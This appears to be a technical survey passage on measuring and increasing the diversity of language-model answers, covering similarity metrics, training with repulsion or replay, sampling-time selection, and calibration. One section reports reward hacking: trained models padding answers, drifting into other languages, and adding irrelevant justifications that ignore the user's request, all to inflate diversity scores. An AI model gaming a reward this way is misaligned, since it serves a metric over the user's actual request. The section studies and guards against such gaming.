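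A same-or-different classifier can learn the distinctions that matter for a task, but its decisions may be inconsistent. If A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, the number of groups depends on the clustering rule. Input length is also a limit. The original NoveltyBench classifier handled only 512 tokens, so Li and colleagues trained a version that handles 8,192.

If a program can check whether two answers differ in the way that matters, it is usually the best similarity measure, because rewording an answer cannot change the result. Few writing tasks can be checked this way.

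### Why answers to one prompt look alike

Answers to the same prompt share a topic, and much of each embedding reflects that topic. Suppose every pair of answers has a cosine similarity of 0.7, the typical value that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. Then a part common to all the answers makes up 70% of each embedding's squared length, and the remaining 30% distinguishes one answer from another.

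A simple remedy is to rescale the similarity s to (s − 0.7)/0.3, so that a typical pair of different ideas scores 0 and a pair of copies still scores 1. But this also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.05 in the original cosine becomes 0.17. Rescaling also leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Some pairs with different ideas have a cosine above 0.8, and they will still count as more alike than two paraphrases with a cosine of 0.8.

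Another remedy is to subtract the average embedding, which removes the common part, but the average should not come from the group being scored. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that after this subtraction, the mean cosine between K vectors of equal length is always −1/(K − 1). For four answers it is −1/3, whether they are two pairs of copies or four different ideas. The determinant can't distinguish these cases either. The centred vectors add up to zero, so they span no volume and the determinant is always 0. With four near-copies, the subtraction leaves mostly small differences in wording, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 makes these look as large as differences between ideas.

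A safer way is to compute the average once, from a large sample of the reference model's answers to the same prompt, and keep it fixed. The vectors of identical answers in a later group then still point the same way after subtracting the average.

Some embedding models also accept an instruction with each text, such as a request to represent a solution's method and ignore its wording. This may reduce the weight of the shared topic, but the embedding may not follow the instruction. A developer can check by comparing scores with and without the instruction on pairs that people have labelled. For mathematics, Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the embedding model. They collected solutions from eight language models, had Llama 3.3 70B label pairs as equivalent or not, and trained on those labels. The resulting measure is tailored to the task, but it also reproduces Llama's labelling mistakes.

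### What people count as different

There is little evidence on how well these measures match human judgments. In tests on human-written texts, Khoriaty and colleagues found that embedding distance performed better than n-gram counts and that the NoveltyBench classifier was 79% accurate. At that rate, the classifier would misjudge about six of the 28 pairs in a group of eight answers.

These results come from texts that were not produced by models trained to score well on the measure. Once a model is trained on a measure, it produces more answers that the measure wrongly counts as different, so the measure is likely to be less accurate on that model's answers.

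Chen and colleagues compared DQO with its baseline on 18 prompts and had both people and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Both preferred DQO on 16 of the prompts. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as highly correlated, but the correlation calculated from their published numbers is only about 0.41. With so few prompts, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. On one prompt, the judge gave DQO 0.80 and people gave it 0.51, almost a tie.

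The judge's written explanations suggest one reason for the disagreement. On general instructions, it credited DQO partly for markdown-like formatting and varied tone, which someone who wants different ideas would not count. The results support using a judge model to decide which of two models is more varied overall, but not to measure the variety of answers to a particular prompt.

### Adding up similarities over a group

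A similarity measure can be accurate for every pair of outputs and still favor the wrong set of outputs. *ProteinZero* penalizes the average cosine similarity between outputs, and its appendix shows that for independent draws this average equals the squared length of the mean embedding. The penalty therefore disappears whenever the embeddings average to zero. *ProteinZero* notes that this may fail to penalize a symmetric collapse onto a few outputs.

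The problem appears with only four answers. In the table, different letters stand for unrelated answers, and −A stands for an answer whose embedding points exactly opposite to A's. L is the matrix of similarities between answers, and I is the identity matrix that DQO adds to it.

| Four answers | Mean cosine over pairs | Squared length of mean | det L | det (L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
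| A, A, −A, −A | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 9 |
| A, A, B, C | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0 | 12 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |

Two opposed clusters score better than four unrelated answers because their average similarity is lower. Real answers to one prompt seldom have opposite embeddings, but two clusters can also score better at ordinary cosine values. Two pairs of copies with a cosine of 0.5 between the pairs have a mean similarity of 0.67, while four different ideas at the typical distance have a mean of 0.70. A model can therefore improve its score by alternating between two distant answers.

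Chen and colleagues saw something like this when they used average distance instead of the determinant to train a model that recommends cities. Of 100 recommendations, 48 were for New Orleans, 37 were for Asheville, and the other 15 were split between two cities. The determinant version recommended eleven cities, but seven of them appeared only once. The chance that two recommendations name the same city was about 38% with average distance and 29% with the determinant, so counting cities overstates the determinant's advantage.

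The determinant has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model is asked to name a planet in the solar system that has no moons. Mercury and Venus are the only correct answers, so four correct samples must include a duplicate. Their determinant is 0 whether the model names each planet twice or Mercury four times, so the model gets no credit for knowing both. A set of four samples can score above 0 only if it includes wrong answers or enough irrelevant variation in wording.

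Adding the identity matrix restores the credit for a more even split. The determinant becomes 5 for four copies, 8 for a split of three to one, and 9 for an even split. But replacing one Mercury with Mars, a wrong answer, raises it from 9 to 12, so answers must still be checked for correctness. With or without the identity matrix, the determinant treats A and −A as the same direction, which matters if the embeddings are centred first.

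*Latent Variable Modeling with Diversity-Inducing Mutual Angular Regularization* (2015), an early paper on this problem, instead scores a set of vectors by the mean angle between them minus the variance of those angles. Two pairs of copies at right angles have a mean angle of 60°, the same as four vectors that are all 60° apart, but the pairs score lower because their angles vary. The variance term also lowers the score of the even split between Mercury and Venus.

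A simpler option is to keep the average over pairs but cap the distance, so that answers score no higher for being very far apart. A same-or-different classifier has this cap built in, since it counts every pair of different answers as 1 and every pair of copies as 0. The averages are then 0 for four copies, 0.5 for a split of three to one, 0.67 for an even split, and 1 for four different answers. The opposed clusters lose their advantage, and a model that names both planets gets credit for it.

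### When a program decides which solutions differ

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid learned measures altogether. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. In their benchmark, ModeBench, the same program also identifies which solution a correct answer represents.

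| Task | Two correct answers are the same solution if |
|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that connected points differ | every point has the same colour |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | the expressions match, ignoring the order within sums and products |
| Write a Python function that returns a factor of each given number | the functions return the same factors |
| Choose algebraic steps that solve for x | the equation passes through the same forms |
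| Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | the ingredients are the same |

The main score is the chance that two correct answers to the same prompt are different solutions. It is 0% if the model always gives the same solution and 50% if the model splits its correct answers evenly between two. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, the score does not rise just because the model gets more answers right.

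They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five tasks with three versions of reinforcement learning. The score fell in 14 of the 15 cases. On the Python task, the model originally solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training it did so for as few as 22.

Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, was correct in all 1,024 attempts at 128 graphs, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same graph were identical. If it had used the known solutions equally often, about 19% would have been identical. This does not show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, because there is no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. The prompts contributed to repetition on the algebra task. When the researchers removed guidance about the order of steps, eight correct answers contained almost 0.9 more different solutions on average.

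Replay was the remedy that worked best across the tasks. The program stores one example of each new solution the model finds, up to 16 solutions per prompt. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, training regularly raises the probability of the stored examples, giving each solution equal weight. Unlike a repulsion term, replay keeps training on a rare solution even after the model has stopped producing it.

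The most direct comparison used Qwen2.5-0.5B and averaged scores over the five tasks. The baseline was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Replay combined with another algorithm, MaxRL, made two correct answers 32 percentage points more likely to differ, while MaxRL alone added 2 points. GAPO, which favours solutions that are rare within the group, added about 23 points, and SetPO, which compares answers by meaning, added 7. Replay with MaxRL also raised the share of problems solved within eight tries by 36 points.

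The SetPO result is weak evidence about essays or stories. On two of the tasks, the answer is only a string of three or six digits, and sentence embeddings probably carry little information about such strings. The competing methods also used fixed settings that were not tuned to the benchmark.

GAPO and replay, by contrast, trained on the same definition of a solution that the test used. d'Aliberti and colleagues checked how much this mattered by merging solutions that differ in trivial ways. On the Python task, they counted a factor and its partner, such as 2 and 9 for the number 18, as the same choice. Replay's gain over Dr. GRPO, measured in distinct solutions per eight answers, fell from 0.43 to 0.08 at one difficulty level and from 0.42 to zero at the next. With differently worded prompts, gains of 0.56 and 0.50 remained, as did most of the effects on other tasks.

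Equal weighting was important to the remedy. When replay favoured the solutions the model found most often, it gave about 0.3 fewer additional solutions per prompt, with no clear difference in accuracy. A strong KL penalty was a good alternative only when the starting model was already varied. On the snack task, it preserved more variety than replay and solved slightly more problems within eight tries, but on the algebra task it solved only 21% of problems, against replay's 82%.

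Replay is also limited by its definition of a solution. On standard mathematics problems, where the program checks only the final answer, all correct derivations count as one solution, so replay stores only one example. Adding replay to MaxRL changed the share of problems solved in 32 tries by at most 3.3 percentage points on four such benchmarks.

### How models have gamed diversity rewards

The mathematics models trained by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues learned to pad their solutions. Li and colleagues' reward for unusual four-word sequences also led to text in other languages. In both cases, the diversity reward covered the whole response, while the correctness check covered only the final answer. A model can add meaningless variety to any text that counts toward diversity but not toward quality.

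Irrelevant detail is harder to detect, because the answer may still be acceptable. In one DARLING example, a user asks for a single website that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is necessary. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. But the user wanted only a website, so the four answers contain three different suggestions, and all four ignore part of the instruction.

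If the embeddings come from the model being trained, the model can also change its score without changing its answers. *ProteinZero* takes its embeddings from the last layer of the network it is training, and the diversity term adjusts that layer directly. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that a penalty on the average cosine between a language model's internal vectors shifted their mean without spreading them more evenly. *ProteinZero* guards against such misleading scores by measuring how many positions differ between finished sequences. On short proteins, the average difference rose from 0.281 to 0.306 after training. The sequences themselves therefore changed, but this comparison includes all the effects of training and does not isolate the diversity term. With a separate, frozen embedding model, training could not change the score by altering the embedding layer.

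Hard problems also encourage gaming, because a model can produce a different answer more easily than a correct one. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) addresses this by capping the diversity reward and giving it only to correct answers. The cap limits how much a model can gain from any trick, even an unanticipated one, but it doesn't stop the model from adding padding after a correct answer.

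*Forty Shades of Blue* adds penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. It also penalizes answers that mention their assigned role, because six answers could differ in their role numbers while repeating the same idea. These penalties block only the tricks they target. A model that cannot write more can still make its answers look different by replacing useful sentences with unusual ones.

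### A test protocol

A developer can test the measure before training and then test whether the model has learned to exploit it.

1. **Decide which differences matter.** For travel advice, it may be the destination. For code, it may be the algorithm. Have two people label a few hundred pairs of the starting model's answers as the same or different, and compare the measure with their labels. If the two people often disagree, the definition needs work before the measure does.

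2. **Make paired edits.** Take real answers and change only the wording of each one, then only the meaning. For "Take the night train to Budapest", the edits might be:

| Edit | Edited answer | Distance from the original should be |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The overnight train will get you to Budapest. | small |
| Translation | Prenez le train de nuit pour Budapest. | small |
| Padding | Take the night train to Budapest. Trains are a popular way to travel. | small |
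| New destination | Take the night train to Bucharest. | large |
| Reversal | Don't take the night train to Budapest. | large |

The test is how often the change in meaning moves the score further than the change in wording. An uninformative measure would score 50%. Word overlap does worse on some of these pairs. For example, the Bucharest version keeps two of the original's three four-word sequences and the paraphrase keeps none, so word overlap rates the Bucharest version as closer to the original.

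3. **Train on one measure and score on another.** The second measure should be of a different kind, such as a same-or-different classifier for a model trained on embedding distance. Two embedding models may share the same faults, and so may two classifiers trained on the same labels. Keep the second measure out of training and out of the choice of settings, or the developer will end up optimizing it too.

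4. **Plot both scores during training.** Include accuracy, length and the share of answers in an unexpected language. If the training score keeps rising while the other stays flat, read the answers that earned the largest diversity rewards. Repeat the paired edits on the trained model's answers, since they may contain tricks that the original ones did not.

5. **Test whether the variety is useful.** d'Aliberti and colleagues withdrew one option from each problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four correct answers still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the share of cases with a surviving answer by 8 to 20 percentage points on four tasks, but hardly at all on algebra. A similar test for travel advice would rule out one city and see what remains.

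6. **Have people group a sample.** Mix answers from the starting model, an ordinary trained model and the model trained with repulsion, and hide which is which. For each prompt, ask people to sort each model's answers into groups that make the same suggestion or tell the same story, and to set aside wrong or unusable ones. Compare the number of acceptable groups per prompt. If the difference between two models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 groups, 50 prompts give a standard error of about 0.2, which is enough to detect a gain of half a group. With 18 prompts, the standard error would be 0.35, and a gain of that size could easily be chance.

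## Repelling answers when sampling, without retraining

A program can also apply repulsion during sampling by making the answers in a batch depend on each other. This requires no training and can work on models that someone else trained, but it can only bring out variety that the model can still produce.

### Particle guidance for images and molecules

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. At each step, a network estimates ∇log p_t(x), the direction in which x becomes more probable at noise level t. Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, generate several samples together and replace this direction, for sample i, with

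∇log p_t(xᵢ) − α_t ∇ₓᵢ Σⱼ k_t(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here k_t is the kernel, and α_t sets how strong the repulsion is. Each sample moves toward probable images and away from the other samples in its batch.

With an RBF kernel, the repulsion has the same form as in SVGD, but each sample follows its own gradient instead of an average over all the particles. The early steps also use a heavily smoothed version of the distribution, so samples can reach separate peaks that SVGD particles would miss. When Corso and colleagues ran SVGD on images, the results were blurry and no more varied.

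In most comparisons, particle guidance made batches of four images more varied at the same level of match to the prompt. It worked better when the kernel compared features from a vision network than when it compared near-pixel-level data. The clearest results are for predicting the three-dimensional shapes that a molecule can take. Guidance reduced the median error from each known shape to the nearest generated one by 8%, so the samples covered more of the known shapes. It reduced the median error from each generated shape to the nearest known one by 19%, so the samples were also more accurate.

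### Why text is harder

Repulsion is harder to apply to text than to images, because a program can change every pixel slightly but can't change a word slightly. Most language models also write from left to right and never revise a token, so there is no complete draft to push away from another. Diverse beam search, an older method, penalizes partial answers that continue with the same tokens as each other. In tests reported in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, its sets of answers varied less in meaning than ordinary samples did.

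Diffusion language models avoid part of this problem. They start from fully masked text and fill it in over several steps, with provisional probabilities for every position. These probabilities are continuous, so a program can adjust them gradually. In *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026) use the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA and, at each step, push every answer away from the earlier ones in the batch, leaving the first unchanged.

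With each method at its best settings, repulsion raised the share of GSM8K problems solved within 16 tries from 83.4% to 88.6%. On HumanEval the share rose from 42.7% to 51.6%, and generation took less than 10% longer. Over 640 samples per problem, repulsion at its best strength solved 129 of the 164 HumanEval problems at least once, compared with 110 for ordinary sampling. On 200 GSM8K problems, ordinary sampling solved 198 and repulsion solved at most 197. Repulsion therefore solved some programming problems that ordinary sampling did not, but on GSM8K it mainly found correct answers in fewer tries.

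### Choosing a varied set from a pool

For ordinary language models, a program can wait until the answers are complete and then choose among them. The method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, called PoolDPP, works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of N answers independently, at an ordinary sampling temperature.
2. Give each answer y a quality score κ(y) = p(y)^(1/T), where p(y) is the model's probability for the whole answer.
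3. Turn each answer into an embedding of length 1.
4. Choose K answers, favouring sets with a large product of quality scores times the determinant of their similarity matrix.

The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span, as in DQO. A determinantal point process (DPP) chooses a set at random, with probability proportional to such a determinant. Suppose the pool has two river metaphors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and one worm metaphor with a similarity of 0.7 to each. For K = 2 and equal quality, the two river metaphors have a determinant of 0.19, and either mixed pair has 0.51. The program returns both river metaphors 16% of the time, compared with 33% if it chose a pair uniformly at random. If the worm metaphor has only a third of the others' quality score, this rises to 36%.

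The global temperature T controls this trade-off. It has a large effect because whole answers differ enormously in probability. If two answers' log-probabilities differ by 20, their quality scores differ by a factor of about 500 million at T = 1 but only 1.5 at T = 50.

PoolDPP can choose the set randomly or greedily. The random version draws a set from the DPP after reweighting each answer by κ(y) divided by the pool sampler's probability of producing it. Its distribution approaches the ideal one over all possible texts, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The greedy version, which has no such guarantee, builds one high-scoring set by repeatedly adding the answer that increases the volume most.

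### What selection gained

The main tests used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each method generated ten continuations for each of 50 open-ended texts from FineWeb and ten solutions for each of 50 GSM8K math problems. Each method also generated three SQL queries for each of 100 database questions from the Ambrosia benchmark that had two or three valid readings. For example, "Which terminals are in airports?" could mean terminals in any airport or terminals in every airport.

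The baselines were ancestral sampling, which draws each answer independently from the model, and clustering, which divides the same pool into K groups by embedding and returns the most probable answer from each. The table uses a favourable setting for each method on each task. FineWeb diversity is the logarithm of the determinant, which is 0 for ten unrelated texts and falls as the texts become more similar.

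| Method | FineWeb log-probability | FineWeb diversity | Ambrosia readings found | Ambrosia queries correct | GSM8K solved in 10 | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | −39.4 | −8.45 | 23.3% | 39.4% | 92.5% | 68.2% |
| Clustering | −40.3 | −4.70 | 24.0% | 36.4% | 90.5% | 56.0% |
| PoolDPP, random | −37.7 | −5.71 | 24.4% | 37.5% | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| PoolDPP, greedy | −40.0 | −2.36 | 25.1% | 32.2% | 91.5% | 50.2% |

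On FineWeb, the greedy version gave much more varied sets than clustering at about the same log-probability. It maximizes the determinant, so some advantage on this measure is built in, but the methods' settings ranked in nearly the same order under a different embedding model and several counts of shared words. Quality was measured only by a text's probability under the model, and no person or judge model rated the continuations.

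The gains on Ambrosia are small. The greedy version found 1.8 percentage points more of the valid readings than ancestral sampling, but its share of correct queries was 7 points lower. Its lead over clustering was 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.6, so the test does not establish that the determinant is better than simple clustering at finding valid readings.

On GSM8K, selection increased variety mostly by adding wrong answers. When the embedding model was instructed to ignore wording, the share of pairs with different final answers rose from 12% with ancestral sampling to 31% with greedy selection. The share of pairs that reached the same answer by different methods hardly changed, from 9% to 11%. Without that instruction, rewording a solution moved its embedding further than changing its final answer usually did.

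Adding each solution's final answer to its embedding improved the similarity measure and raised the share of problems solved in ten tries to 97.5%, close to the 98.7% for which the pool contained a correct solution. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, greedy selection solved 77.7% in ten tries, compared with 73.5% for ancestral sampling at the same temperature. Clustering solved 76.3%, too close to greedy selection to tell which is better.

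Generating the pool of answers takes much longer than selecting from it. On one A100 graphics processor, the 400 FineWeb continuations took about 20 seconds to generate, and greedy selection took 13 milliseconds. All 400 have to be generated even if the user receives only ten.

### Answers that never enter the pool

Selection cannot return an answer that the model never generates. If an answer has probability p, a pool of N independent samples contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

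| Probability of the answer | Pool of 16 | Pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 87% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2% |

A larger pool of samples can recover an answer that post-training made uncommon, but not one that it made extremely rare. To have a 95% chance of including an answer with probability p, the pool needs about 3/p samples, or 30,000 when p is 0.0001.

On Ambrosia, pools of 200 queries contained at most 42% of the valid readings on average. At a temperature of 1.0, coverage was 31% with 25 queries, 36% with 100 and 38% with 200, so eight times as many queries added only 7 points. Some readings may be missing because of SQL errors rather than collapse, since a query counted only if it returned exactly the right result.

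For all four methods in the table, the selection step also found only 51% to 53% of the readings present in the pool. A perfect selector would have found them all, since each method returns three queries and there are at most three valid readings. Better selection could raise the greedy version's 25% to about 39%, but going higher would require better proposals.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get unusual proposals is to raise the sampling temperature, but this changes every token choice, including those where only one token is right. Suppose a model chooses between two ideas with odds of 99 to 1 and then writes 100 tokens of exact code, where the odds at each token are 9,999 to 1 in favor of the right token over a single wrong one. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of all these odds. The rarer idea rises from 1% to 9%, but the chance of at least one wrong token rises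 from 1% to 63%.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, found that high temperatures lowered accuracy in mathematical reasoning by introducing wrong continuations at sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to predict this risk at each token and switched to the most probable token when the risk was high. Coverage in the Ambrosia pools also peaked at a temperature of 1.3 and fell at 1.5, where many of the longer queries no longer ran.

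In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more extreme settings on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They measured diversity with the Vendi score of 128 answers, after removing low-quality ones. For everyday chat prompts, the score rose from 2.4 at a temperature of 1 to 3.3 at a temperature of 3, with the choice limited to the ten most likely tokens. For stories, the same change lowered the score from 5.3 to 3.1, and at a temperature of 5 hardly any acceptable stories remained.

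Changing the sampling temperature has limits as a way to increase diversity. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model's text the same entropy as its training data, but the text was less like that data on two measures of quality. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that using several temperatures in one batch typically brings modest gains over a single temperature tuned to the number of samples.

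### Asking for a list

A model can also take earlier answers into account if it writes several in one response. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to give five answers with their probabilities, sampled at random from either the full distribution or its unlikely end. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for a list it gives the most typical list, which contains different jokes.

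In creative writing, this prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. On a poem task, the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.4% for variety in meaning. After DPO, direct prompting retained 24% of that variety and verbalized sampling retained 67%. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of poems 1.90 with direct prompting, 2.07 with a plain list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so the list accounted for nearly all the gain. These results suggest that a different prompt can still draw varied answers from the same weights, although Karouzos and colleagues concluded that collapse lies in the weights.

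Newer comparisons cast doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked for up to 50 answers to simple questions with many correct ones. Compared with a plain request, asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage of the known answers from 88.6% to 89.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%. Geng and colleagues, who tuned the length of the list and sampled up to 512 answers per prompt, also found that plain lists often beat the more elaborate methods.

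Long lists of answers decline in quality or repeat themselves, and separate requests can return much the same list. In Geng and colleagues' method, the model names the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each decision, the model lists options and an outside random number generator picks one, and later options depend on earlier picks. On chat prompts with Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers made this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. Each answer takes several requests to the model, however, so the saving in computation is smaller than the reduction in the number of answers.

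The outside generator is essential. When Claude picked from its own lists instead, Claude kept choosing options near the middle, which cut the Vendi score from 10.6 to 5.3. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states the same problem more generally.

### When training is still necessary

Sampling-time methods suit a user who wants several answers at once and can discard the bad ones. To test whether these methods are enough, a developer can draw 200 answers to each of a few dozen prompts, group the acceptable ones by idea, and do the same with prompts that ask for a list of answers. If the 200 answers contain ideas that ten ordinary samples usually miss, selecting from them can supply those ideas. If the ideas appear only in the lists, asking for a list is the better tool. With a closed model that does not provide token probabilities,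 selection is an option only if the selector treats all acceptable answers as equally good.

If neither contains them, the model needs training on answers from another source, such as the base model in ReDiPO. A similarity penalty during training has the same limit, so it would not help by itself.

Training is also preferable when most people ask once and read one answer. Repulsion within a batch doesn't vary the answers across separate conversations, and generating a large pool for each user would multiply the computation. Training is preferable, too, when the variety should match a known distribution, such as the opinions of a population. Selection by volume only spreads answers out, whereas *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can bring variety toward a target whether the model starts with too little or too much.

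Sampling can also supply data for training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on solutions to them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the questions came from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3% when they came from plain lists and to 36.1% when they came from verbalized sampling.

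## Checking what repulsion does to calibration

A model may vary its answers because it is unsure of a fact, because people disagree, or because many answers are equally good. These cases are easy to confuse, but each has its own standard and test.

| Prompt | What the variety should match | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question | The strength of the model's evidence | Claims with a probability of 80% are true 80% of the time |
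| A question of opinion | The share of people who hold each view | Answers match a survey |
| A request for a story | No fixed distribution, as long as the stories are good | Samples contain many distinct, acceptable stories |

As a model learns more, its answers to factual questions should vary less. But even with perfect information about a survey's results, it should give the minority view as often as the minority holds it. Repulsion terms are best suited to stories, where no evidence favours one good answer over another.

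### Calibration error

The usual measure for factual questions is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 95%, and 54 of those answers (90%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 70%, and 16 (40%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15.

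ECE can be low even when the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The model is right 70% of the time overall, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer 70% confidence. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), penalizes this. Lower is better, and the score is 0.19 for the original model and 0.21 for one that always gives 70%. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out.

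On multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence can be the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 answers to each question, groups those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and uses the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. This measure is more relevant to repulsion, which changes how often each answer appears.

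### Post-training usually makes models overconfident

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the best-known early evidence, for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in newer models by measuring ECE on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

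| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose in every case. With the chat template, the smallest Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.42 is about what it would have if it were certain of every answer.

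Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests with sampled answers. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version trained only by imitation were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree. Making the common answer less likely on those questions would reduce the model's prediction loss, so training on ordinary text prediction should already have made this correction, provided the model can identify those questions. Reinforcement learning and DPO use other objectives, which don't guarantee the correction. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a further round of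 imitation training restored a Qwen3 model's calibration after reinforcement learning had degraded it.

But some models' answers are already too varied. When Nakkiran and colleagues let models reason step by step on GSM8K, both base and post-trained models were underconfident. For the base models, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. A repulsion term that spread the final answers further would have made the underconfidence worse.

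Base models are also a doubtful standard for long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average uncertainty over its own text with its prediction loss on human text, which should be equal. In base models the uncertainty was too high and grew as the text went on. Instruction tuning reduced the uncertainty, leaving too little in the largest models, but also made models worse at predicting human text. Returning a tuned model to its base level of variety could therefore make its text too varied.

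### Soft Preference Learning

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method behind the more varied doctor stories, changes how training controls a model's spread. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) is high when the model spreads its probability widely. RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy a separate weight, α, so the objective becomes

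average of r(y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

and the target distribution is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

If α equals β, this is the ordinary target. Otherwise it is the ordinary target raised to the power β/α, so α/β acts like a temperature on whole answers. Raising it makes the answers' probabilities more even without changing their ranking, whereas raising the usual token temperature can change the ranking because it rescales each token choice separately.

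SPL doesn't need a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, it can maximize

log σ(α log(π(y)/π(y′)) − β log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Setting α = β gives ordinary DPO.

In the survey about income inequality, 55% of people chose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Suppose the reference model finds the four options equally likely and the reward reproduces these shares exactly. SPL's target then gives each option a probability proportional to its share raised to the power 1/α. With β = 0.1, the results are:

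| α | Global temperature | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (RLHF or DPO) | 1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 88.3% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

A global temperature of 2 was enough to vary the doctor's name and family in the stories, but it would leave the survey answer almost as one-sided as before.

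Matching the survey requires α = 1, which weakens the reference model's influence. With β = 0.1, a text that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only about four times less likely before the reward is counted. The reward alone then has to exclude nearly all the nonsense. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high global temperatures and that intermediate settings worked best.

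They also describe the model at α = 1 as well calibrated, but its probabilities match the raters' preferences. If 55% of raters preferred a false claim, the target would give that claim a probability of 55%.

#### Diversity and calibration results

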